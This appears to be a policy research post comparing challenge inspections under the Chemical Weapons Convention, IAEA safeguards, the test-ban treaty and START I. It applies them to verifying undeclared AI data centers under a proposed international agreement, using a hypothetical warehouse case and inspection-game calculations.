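The OPCW reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that since 1997 no member had requested either a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the convention's procedure for suspected attacks.

Sudan is the most obvious recent candidate for a challenge inspection. The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, and imposed sanctions. Sudan denied it and complained that the United States had not taken the matter to the OPCW, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. In a June *Note Verbale* (2025), Mauritania asked the OPCW's Executive Council to consider the allegations. In October, Human Rights Watch called for an OPCW investigation, including through a challenge inspection,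 and urged the United States to publish its evidence, MyJoyOnline reported.

In March, the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) asked Sudan to declare any chemical munitions and production facilities. The *Washington Post* later reported on videos, documents and messages suggesting that Sudan had built a secret stock of chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. In September, The National (2026) pointed out that any member could trigger a challenge inspection.

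In late November, governments were still asking Sudan for explanations. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), the OPCW's head said on November 23 that some members had requested clarification under Article IX and that the organization had offered Sudan technical help. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the next day, members approved a new group of African states for the Council that leaves Sudan out from May 2027. Even with a seat, Sudan could not have voted on an inspection of its own territory.

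### Why nobody has requested one

Deterrence is one possible explanation. If governments expect inspectors to arrive anywhere within days, they may decide not to build secret weapons plants, leaving nothing to inspect. This may have happened in some countries, but nobody can count the plants that governments chose not to build. Deterrence can't be the whole explanation, because governments keep accusing each other of violations. Sudan is one example, and Iran is another. The United States and several allies believe that Iran has long had an illicit program, according to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. If the accusers believe what they say, they must have another reason for not requesting an inspection.

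A better explanation is that a request can easily backfire. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site contains chemical weapons, and an inspection would find them half the time if they were there. The inspection then has a 60% chance of finding nothing. By Bayes' rule, a clean result should lower the accuser's estimate only from 80% to 67%, but the accused state would present it as proof of innocence. The accuser would also have to reveal some of its intelligence to make the request.

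A member that requests an inspection can also expect one in retaliation. The United States has been particularly worried about this. In 1984 it proposed challenge inspections with no right of refusal, but by 1991 it was arguing for weaker ones, largely to protect its own secret sites. The American law that implements the convention lets the president deny an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should admit inspectors whom the United States might turn away.

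Governments also have less confrontational options than challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Syria without anyone invoking the challenge procedure. The British and German governments each asked for help after a poisoning. Such missions are better suited to investigating attacks on individuals than the challenge procedure, which is designed for searching a building. But a government that is hiding a weapons plant is unlikely to invite inspectors to it.

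Critics have argued that countries should request challenge inspections more often. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria. This would have been more consistent with the convention, but Syria might not have let inspectors see anything useful, and the inspection timetable is hard to keep in a war zone.

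States seem to have never requested a challenge inspection more because they fear a failed request and have easier options than because the procedure deters violations. These two reasons also reinforce each other. The longer nobody uses the procedure, the more dramatic a first request would be, and the less reason a violator has to worry about one.

### Whether inspectors could arrive in time

The OPCW says it is ready to carry out a challenge inspection. It trains inspectors for such inspections and keeps equipment and a mobile laboratory available. But many member states haven't completed the paperwork that would let a team arrive quickly.

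At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other points of entry that inspectors should use. Only 94 had either provided clearance numbers for unscheduled flights or explained how to get them quickly. For 107 members, the OPCW had no information about which radio frequencies its inspectors could use. About three-quarters of members met the visa requirement or had promised to. The rest issued visas for shorter periods than required, gave incomplete answers, or did not answer.

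A cooperative government could solve these problems quickly, so they would not necessarily prevent an inspection. A government that wanted more time could use each one as a reason for delay without openly refusing. The OPCW also warns that its seven-year limit on staff service makes it difficult to keep people with the right experience, though it has been able to rehire former inspectors since late 2024. Nobody there can have experience of a real challenge inspection, so it has to rely on exercises and its work in places like Syria.

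### Special inspections and complementary access

The IAEA's standard inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows a special inspection if the agency considers that it can't do its job with the information the state has provided. The agency must first consult the state, and INFCIRC/153 sets no deadline for these consultations. The agency also needs the state's consent to visit additional locations. If the state refuses, the agency's board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay.

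The agency has used this power very rarely. In 1992 Romania's new government invited a special inspection, which confirmed that the previous regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. In 1993 North Korea refused one. Syria refused further access to Al Kibar after the June 2008 visit. The agency spent three years asking for cooperation without calling for a special inspection, and its board eventually reported Syria to the UN Security Council on other evidence. Demanding a special inspection would have forced a confrontation, and the agency had no way to make Syria comply.

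Complementary access has been much more useful. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site can visit another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency makes more than a hundred such visits in a typical year.

The agency needs no specific suspicion to look around a declared nuclear site. For many other declared places, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts, it needs a question or inconsistency to resolve, and it normally gives the state a chance to explain first. The protocol also lets inspectors take environmental samples at places the state hasn't declared. If the state can't provide access to such a place, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the agency's needs at a nearby location or by other means. Managed access also applies at undeclared places.

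States are probably more willing to accept complementary access because it is routine. A request doesn't amount to an accusation, and it is less likely to offend when the agency makes a hundred others that year. Most visits are also to places the state has already described, where it has less reason to object. When the agency has a suspicion, access under the protocol can be slow. In January 2020 it asked Iran for access to two undeclared locations, and inspectors did not get in until late August and September.

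### The test-ban treaty and START I

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a detailed inspection procedure, but the treaty is not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Any member could request an inspection based on data from the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations, the member's own technical means, or both. Information from human spies could not be used to justify a request. The accused state would have 72 hours to explain the suspicious event.

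The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have to decide within 96 hours of the request, and at least 30 members would have to approve. The team would arrive within six days of the request and could search a continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometers. An inspection could last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. Drilling for radioactive samples would need a further vote.

START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that was in force from 1994 to 2009, also provided for "suspect-site inspections" to confirm that neither side was secretly assembling mobile long-range missiles or their first stages. Either side could send inspectors without giving a reason or needing a vote, but only to facilities that the two sides had listed in advance. Visiting any other place required the other side's agreement. The inspections were a reasonable way to monitor the factories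 best able to build such missiles, but they couldn't have found a secret factory.

### The choices that matter most

| Type of inspection | Who starts it | Grounds needed | Vote | Time allowed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member | A concern, and the information behind it | 31 of 41 can stop it | Up to 120 hours from minimum notice to entry, if undeclared | None |
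| IAEA special inspection | The agency | Inadequate information from the state | None to request it; the board can demand access | No fixed limit | Romania, 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Complementary access | The agency | Depends on the place | None | 24 hours' notice, or about 2 during another visit | Over a hundred a year |
| Test-ban inspection | Any member | Monitoring data or other technical evidence | 30 of 51 must approve | Up to 6 days from request to arrival | None; not in force |
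| START I suspect-site inspection | Either party | None | None | Short notice | Ended with the treaty in 2009 |

If states initiate inspections, they can use what their intelligence agencies know, but every request becomes a dispute between two governments. An international agency looks more neutral, but it depends on its members for money and information, and it may avoid a confrontation it expects to lose, as the Syrian case shows.

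The voting rule determines what happens when governments abstain. Suppose 20 Council members support an inspection, five oppose it and the rest abstain. The inspection would go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where stopping it takes 31 votes, but not under the test-ban treaty, where approving it takes 30. A country with powerful allies could probably persuade many members to abstain, so inspectors have a much better chance under a rule that requires votes to stop an inspection. The same rule makes frivolous requests harder to stop, so the convention has the Council review requests for abuse afterwards.

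How long an inspection can be delayed depends on how long the evidence lasts. An underground nuclear explosion produces radioactive gases that can seep out for weeks. Half of the xenon-133 decays in about five days and half of the argon-37 in about 35, so roughly 45% of the xenon and 89% of the argon remain after six days. Traces of some chemical weapons last even longer. British scientists found sarin residues in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an attack. Chlorine is harder to trace, and a truck can remove a stock of chlorine cylinders in one night, so a five-day delay that is tolerable for some other violations would be far too long.

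No treaty lets inspectors enter a site by force, so each has to address what happens when a state refuses. Refusing a valid inspection violates the Chemical Weapons Convention, even if the site contains nothing prohibited. The convention's Executive Council can recommend action to the full membership, which can suspend the state's rights or take the case to the UN. Under START I, by contrast, a party could decline a visit to an unlisted site without violating the treaty.

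Refusing an inspection is also evidence of a violation, and managed access makes that evidence stronger because a state whose secrets would be well protected has fewer innocent reasons to refuse. Suppose that 80% of guilty states would refuse an inspection, but 10% of innocent ones would too, to protect unrelated secrets. If other governments initially think there is a 5% chance of a violation, a refusal raises their estimate to 30%. If managed access protects those secrets well enough that only 5% of innocent states still refuse, a refusal raises it to 46%. These rates are invented, and the effect would be smaller if guilty states learned to let inspectors in and hide the evidence behind a cover.

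## Challenge inspections of suspected computing sites

Several writers on AI agreements have proposed challenge inspections, usually in a sentence or two. The most detailed proposal is a clause in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, but it omits much of what the Chemical Weapons Convention specifies.

### What the proposals specify

Baker sketched a system for tracking AI chips that uses challenge inspections to resolve suspicions about secret chip factories and data centers. The inspections are useful because other evidence is often ambiguous or easy to dismiss. Baker doesn't say who could request one. The sketch would make inspection results clearer by requiring states to report where their advanced AI chips are and to keep data-center chips only in certain kinds of places, such as data centers and storage sites. A thousand data-center chips in an unreported furniture warehouse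 would then be a violation, whatever they were used for.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest short-notice inspections like those of the chemical weapons inspectorate. The suggestion is one sentence long and comes in a passage about visits to declared data centers. It doesn't cover who could request an inspection, how much notice the host would get, or how much of the site inspectors could see.

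Baker and colleagues see challenge inspections only as a supplement, since somebody has to find a suspicious site first. Daley describes a secretariat, governed jointly by the United States and China, that would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation.

Under the challenge inspection clause by Scher and colleagues, any party with credible information may request an inspection, and the agreement's technical body can also prompt one with its own analysis. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with up to five days for an undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of acceptable ones. No party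 has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory, unless the Council changes the limit.

The Council's only initial members are the United States and China. Each could veto an inspection of its own territory, so the clause as written works mainly against other countries, even though these two are the best able to run a large secret project.

It also sets no deadline for the Council's decision and no rules for drawing a perimeter. Scher and colleagues don't say how long inspectors may stay, what they may measure, what the host may cover, or what happens if the two countries can't agree on a team.

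### A suspicious warehouse

Suppose a satellite analyst notices a warehouse with enough cooling equipment to remove 10 megawatts of heat, enough for a data center with about 10,000 H100s. The warehouse is in a smaller country that has joined the agreement, but it isn't on the register. The local utility's records show nearly constant power demand day and night, but this adds little evidence because many industrial sites also have heavy cooling and steady demand. Then an electrician who worked there tells a foreign embassy that the halls are full of servers. The embassy's government estimates a 30% chance that the site is an undeclared AI cluster.

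The government can start by asking the host for an explanation, which the draft requires within five days. The host replies that the warehouse is a cryptocurrency mine. A mine would explain the heat, the electricity use and the servers, but the claim is easy to test. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can verify a mine's output quickly and with near-certainty, and the machines' power use roughly indicates how much they should have produced. Suppose the owner can show only about a third of the expected output. The government now puts the chance of a violation at 50%.

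Bad explanations have also helped nuclear inspectors. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but according to Baker, the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Asking for an explanation, however, warns the host several days before anyone requests an inspection. If the government thinks the operator could clear the building in that time, it should skip this step, which the draft doesn't appear to require.

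A 24-hour period begins once the United States and China approve a government's request for an inspection. During that time the site may be under surveillance, and officials from "a Party" may search people and vehicles as they leave. Read literally, that wording lets the host's own police conduct the searches, which would be useless if the host were involved in the violation. The requesting country should have people near the gate before the Council announces its decision.

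Ten thousand H100s, at eight to a server, fill 1,250 servers, which together weigh about 160 tonnes at roughly 130 kilograms each. In 24 hours an operator could erase every drive and perhaps remove a large share of the servers, but observers at the gate would see the trucks. The transformers and the cooling plant would almost certainly still be there when the inspectors arrived.

The two countries also need a perimeter for the inspection. If they borrow the rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser proposes it. The perimeter should include the substation, the generators, the cooling plant, and any neighboring building that shares power or data cables with the warehouse. If it is drawn tightly around the warehouse, the chips could be just outside it.

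### What inspectors could check

Almost all the electricity that enters the building turns into heat, so inspectors can begin by accounting for the power. If 10 megawatts come in and the mining machines use 3, something else is using the other 7. The inspectors can follow the power cables and cooling pipes until they find it.

| What inspectors examine | What it could show | What could mislead them |
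|---|---|---|
| Power supply | How much the site can draw, how much it draws now, and when the load began | Generators on the site, or equipment that the operator has switched off |
| Cooling | How much heat the site can remove, and from which rooms | A mine or a cold store may have similar equipment |
| Chips | Their type and number, and whether their serial numbers are on the register | Rooms that the host keeps closed |
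| Network links | Whether fast links join the servers, and whether cables lead to other sites | Links that the operator has disconnected |
| Staff | What the building is for, who ordered the equipment, and what left recently | Witnesses who are loyal, frightened or coached |

Scher and colleagues expect a large data center to be immediately recognizable from the inside. Inspectors who find the chips can establish a violation without counting all 10,000, because the draft requires registration of as few as 17 H100s in one building. The full count would help them judge how serious the violation is. They may also be able to use serial numbers to trace the buyer, and perhaps other chips from the same shipment.

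In Baker's procedure for declared data centers, inspectors watch the exits of rooms and check whatever leaves a room they haven't yet searched, to keep staff from moving equipment between rooms ahead of them. The same precaution makes sense in challenge inspections of suspected sites.

Fast links between servers would suggest training, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference, according to Scher and colleagues. This would help inspectors work out what the operator was doing, but an unregistered cluster of this size is a violation either way.

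Managed access could work quite well for these inspections, because inspectors can count servers without reading any files. The agreement could let the host blank its screens and keep inspectors away from stored data, but it would have to forbid the host from covering the racks, disconnecting cables or switching off equipment during the visit. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow range of questions agreed beforehand, which would let an electrician describe the wiring without revealing anything about a customer's work.

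Wasil and colleagues have a longer list of checks for declared data centers, including the chips' activity logs and the operator's training records. Inspectors would learn more from these, but they would also see more of the operator's secrets. Most of these checks would be less useful in a hidden data center, because an operator who hides a data center is unlikely to keep honest records there. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as one way to defeat inspections.

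### What the visit could settle

If the inspectors see every room, trace the power and find only mining machines, they can be confident that the warehouse contains no large AI cluster now. They can't tell whether it held one last month or whether another building holds one, so the country's other sites remain about as suspicious as before.

If inspectors find 7,000 unregistered H100s, the violation is clear, but they may not know who is responsible. The owner could have deceived the government, or the government could own the company. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the violation, since a host government should normally find out about it before foreign inspectors do. The host's silence would suggest it was involved, though a small country with few inspectors might have missed the violation.

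The hardest result to interpret is an empty hall with 7 megawatts of unused power and cooling capacity. The owner might have removed a cluster the week before the inspection, or might be waiting for more cryptocurrency mining machines. Dust, cut cables, delivery records and electricity meter readings could help inspectors tell which explanation is right, but this evidence might be inconclusive.

A visit is least useful for finding out what the operator trained, because the drives may be blank by the time inspectors arrive. Power records can still put an upper limit on how much computation the site performed. If 10,000 H100s had run for six months at 40% of their peak speed, they could have performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could conclude that the cluster had probably not completed a run of 10^26 FLOP on its own, but they couldn't rule out as many as sixty runs of 10^24 FLOP, the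 size at which the draft's ban begins.

### When a request is worth making

A government should request an inspection if

chance of a violation × chance of finding it × harm avoided > cost of the inspection

Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit, finding a violation avoids 100 units of harm, and inspectors detect half of the violations that exist. An inspection is worth requesting if the chance of a violation is above 2%, because at 2% the expected benefit (0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1) equals the cost. The warehouse, at 50%, is far above that threshold.

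A threshold of 2% seems too low for a real challenge inspection. Only one in a hundred requests made right at the threshold would find anything, and governments would soon stop taking requests seriously. The cost has to include the damage that a failed accusation does to later ones, and the exposure of any source behind the request. In this case, the host might work out who had talked to the embassy. If the full cost is 20, the threshold rises to 40%, and the warehouse is only just worth a request.

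An inspection also prevents less harm the later it happens. Ten thousand H100s take about ten months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Watching a suspected warehouse for another month might make a 50% suspicion much firmer, or remove it, but a tenth of the run could be completed in that time. The same chips perform 10^24 FLOP in three days, so no plausible inspection would arrive in time to stop a run of that size, and it could only prevent the next one. The best time to request an inspection is during the building's construction, if anyone has noticed it by then.

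### How the violation rate responds to inspections

So far we have treated the chance of a violation as fixed, but it depends partly on how often inspectors visit. If they never visit, cheating is safe and becomes more common. Constant visits would leave hardly anyone cheating, so they would be a waste of money. Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem, known as the inspection game, since the early 1960s. Dresher (1962) analyzed how to spread a limited number of inspections over time in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*.

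In the simplest version, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the other side decides whether to cheat, and neither knows the other's choice. With the numbers above, the equilibrium violation rate is 2%. If the rate were higher, inspecting would be worthwhile, so the inspector would inspect more and the other side would cheat less. If it were lower, inspecting would not be worthwhile, so the inspector would stop and cheating would become attractive again.

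The violator has a similar calculation to make. Let G be the gain from a violation that nobody detects, L the loss if caught, and c the chance of being caught. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − c)G − cL. It is a bad bet if

c > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 30, the chance of being caught has to exceed 10/40, or 25%, to deter this violator. Since inspectors find only half of the violations they look for, they must inspect more than half the time. If they found only a fifth, even constant inspection would not be enough.

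In this game, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce the violation rate. If L rises from 30 to 90, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter the violator, so the inspector can inspect 20% of the time instead of 50%. The violation rate stays at 2%, because that is the rate at which inspecting becomes worth its cost to the inspector. Cheaper or more effective inspections do reduce the violation rate. If inspections found 80% of violations instead of half, it would fall to 1.25%.

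*A Price Leadership Method for Solving the Inspector's Non-Constant-Sum Game* (Maschler, 1966) shows that an inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate in advance and sticking to it. If the announced rate is slightly above 50%, a violator can expect to lose by cheating, so a rational one stops altogether. The inspector then has to keep paying for visits that it expects to find nothing, and the announcement only works if the other side believes it. An inspector can't make this kind of commitment if a council argues over each request, but a treaty could create it by requiring an inspection whenever a site showed certain agreed signals.

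*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys more realistic versions of the game, including ones with false alarms and several inspections over time. The 2% is not a forecast for AI. Nobody knows G or L, and the two governments may estimate them very differently. A country also doesn't decide each week whether to have a secret data center, because building one takes many months. The simple game also ignores satellite images and whistleblowers, although inspectors would mostly choose sites based on such evidence.

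The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention is another reason to be cautious about the simple game. Inspections are fairly frequent in the game, but there has never been a challenge inspection under the convention, probably because of political consequences that the game omits.

The deterrence condition is more useful than the 2% because it shows which assumptions matter. If a government thinks secret training could give it a decisive lead, G might be 90 instead of 10, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 75%. Daley makes a related point about the agreement as a whole. Two countries that expect to stay roughly level may each want warning of what the other is doing, but a country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring. L might also be only 5 if the Council can't agree on a punishment, and with G at 10 the required chance would then be 67%.

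### Vetoes, delay and refusal

With only two members, the Council has no good voting rule for inspections of either one. If both must agree, the accused country has a veto. If the accused can't vote, the accuser decides alone, so either country can send inspectors into the other whenever it likes. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by having 41 council members, most of which have no stake in a given dispute. An AI agreement could use a larger council or a standing panel of people from other countries, though neither superpower would give up its veto easily.

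A veto might not end the matter, because the accuser could still take the draft's protective actions, such as military strikes. An innocent country might therefore prefer to let inspectors in and avoid a much more dangerous dispute. But the threat gives a country a reason to admit inspectors only if the country believes it, and a threat to bomb an American or Chinese data center might not be credible.

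The 24-hour limit starts only when the Council calls for the inspection. Before that, the Council can ask for more information or fail to decide. A deadline for the Council would probably speed up inspections more than cutting the 24 hours to 12. The chemical weapons rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it within 12 hours, would be a good model.

A delay of a few days might be tolerable for a large cluster if people were watching the exits, but it would be much worse for a cluster of a hundred chips, which one truck could carry. Challenge inspections therefore work best for large clusters, because small ones are harder to find and have to be inspected faster.

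Host governments can also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. The second rule is safer because the other parties wouldn't have to prove what was in the building before responding. They should still distinguish a finding of refusal from a finding of covert AI computing, because a government that turns inspectors away from a signals intelligence center has broken the rules but may have no AI cluster there.

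### Secrets and military sites

Governments will be most reluctant to open military and intelligence sites to inspectors. These sites are also good places to hide a secret project because they already have guards, fences and secrecy.

Inspectors could resolve many of these cases by measuring power use, without entering the building. If all the supply lines together carry 200 kilowatts, and the site has no generators or large batteries, the building isn't running 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would need to measure for long enough to rule out a temporary shutdown. The method works less well at a base that legitimately uses 10 megawatts, where the host would have to show what the power was for.

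Even this would reveal something, since a foreign intelligence agency could, for instance, tell from the readings when a base was busy. Daley argues that arms control has always had this problem and that AI makes it worse, because attempts to solve each part interfere with one another. Access that gives inspectors more assurance may also expose secrets. If the host restricts access, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI analysis of the readings helps inspectors find violations, but it also lets them infer more about everything else.

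Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. They argue that states need enough transparency to judge compliance, but an adversary can use the same access to learn where to strike in a later war.

This is a serious objection to detailed monitoring of what a cluster is doing. It is a weaker objection to inspecting a building only to determine whether it contains a large cluster, because that requires few measurements and no access to models or data. The parties could also agree that inspectors will leave with only a yes-or-no answer and a few supporting figures, although the inspectors would still remember what they saw.

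The draft's clause on challenge inspections lets inspectors pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but a later paragraph undermines this protection. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, explicitly including inspection results, and forbids it to filter the material. A third country might reasonably conclude that whatever inspectors learned would reach both countries' intelligence services. Restricting the later paragraph to the agreed findings would fix this.

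### After an ambiguous result

Most writing on AI verification barely covers how to respond to a violation. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future work, except to note that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a milder response than an illegal training run. An ambiguous inspection result is even harder to respond to, because governments that disagreed beforehand can each read it as proof that they were right.

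Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They could then investigate the suspicious site or organization more intensively, and after that ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases they could demand that the party switch off some or all of its AI clusters while the investigation continued. Other governments could also impose part of the normal penalty.

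For the empty hall in the warehouse, clarification would mean asking for the equipment orders, the electricity bills and the names of the movers. A focused investigation would trace where the trucks went and interview the people who installed the racks. Inspectors could also leave a meter on the power supply to detect any renewed use of the hall. Switching off the country's declared clusters would be a poor response, because it would be expensive and any missing chips would be somewhere else.

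The case for partial penalties is that without them, a party could commit a serious violation through a series of small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. This is a real danger, but penalties for ambiguous results will sometimes fall on innocent countries, and that weakens deterrence. A country that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. If an innocent country has a chance f of suffering the full penalty, cheating is a bad bet only if

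c > (G + fL) / (G + L)

With G = 10, L = 30 and f = 10%, the required chance of being caught rises from 25% to about 33%. The penalty for an ambiguous result should therefore be small or easy to reverse. Extra monitoring of the site is a good choice because an honest country loses little from it.

Settling as much of this as possible before the first inspection would help. Daley proposes that the parties define a significant breach in advance, and they could also agree in advance on how to respond to ambiguous findings. For example, they could agree that any site with unexplained power and cooling above 5 megawatts must have a meter for two years. Such a rule is much easier to accept before anyone knows whose warehouse it will apply to.

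### Inspections that need no evidence

A challenge inspection needs a lead, and a well-hidden site may never produce one. One remedy would be to let each party carry out up to a set number of inspections a year anywhere in the other's territory without giving a reason.

The draft's limit of 20, by contrast, caps inspections that still need credible information and the Council's consent. It applies to each country's territory, whoever makes the requests, so a country's friends could use up its 20 inspections on innocent buildings if the Council approved. A separate allowance for each requesting country would prevent this and discourage frivolous requests, because every wasted visit would count against the requester's own allowance.

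A quota would also protect sources, because the government in the warehouse example could act on the electrician's report without disclosing it. The visits would be routine, like the IAEA's complementary access, so a search that found nothing would not embarrass anyone.

An inspection quota deters less when there are more candidate sites. Suppose a country has 100 large sites that the register doesn't explain, one of them is a secret data center, and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. If a visit always exposes the violation, the chance of detection is 20%, just short of the 25% needed to deter the violator in the earlier example. Inspectors would need 26 visits, or 51 if a visit exposes the violation only half the time. If a small cluster could be in any of 10,000 buildings, 20 random visits would be almost useless, with a 0.2% chance of reaching the right one. Inspectors would do much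 better to use most of their visits on the most suspicious sites and choose the rest at random, so that no site is completely safe.

Inspectors would also have to decide when to use their visits, which was Dresher's original problem. Suppose they have one visit left for two periods, a visit always catches a violation in progress, and the violator gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 1 if caught. Inspectors do best by using the visit in the first period with a probability of one-third and otherwise saving it for the second. If they always used it in the first, the violator would wait until the second. Under a yearly limit, a host that received its last visit at the end of September could not be inspected again until January. In those three months, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Letting inspectors carry unused visits into the next year would make it easier to keep one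 in reserve.

Quotas have some precedent. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, as Wasil and colleagues note, but those were tightly structured visits to count and check particular weapons. A right to enter any building in the country would be far more intrusive, and each side would be tempted to use its visits to inspect the other's most interesting military sites. They could reduce that temptation by limiting the quota to buildings with a power supply above, say, 1 megawatt, and by measuring power use from outside military sites.

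Even with those limits, a quota of 20 would be a lot to ask of two governments that distrust each other. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't close a gap of four inspections. A quota of perhaps five visits a year in each country might be a reasonable start, alongside challenge inspections for sites where there is real evidence of a violation. Five visits wouldn't deter a determined violator on their own, but they would give inspectors practice and make unexpected visits to warehouses more routine.
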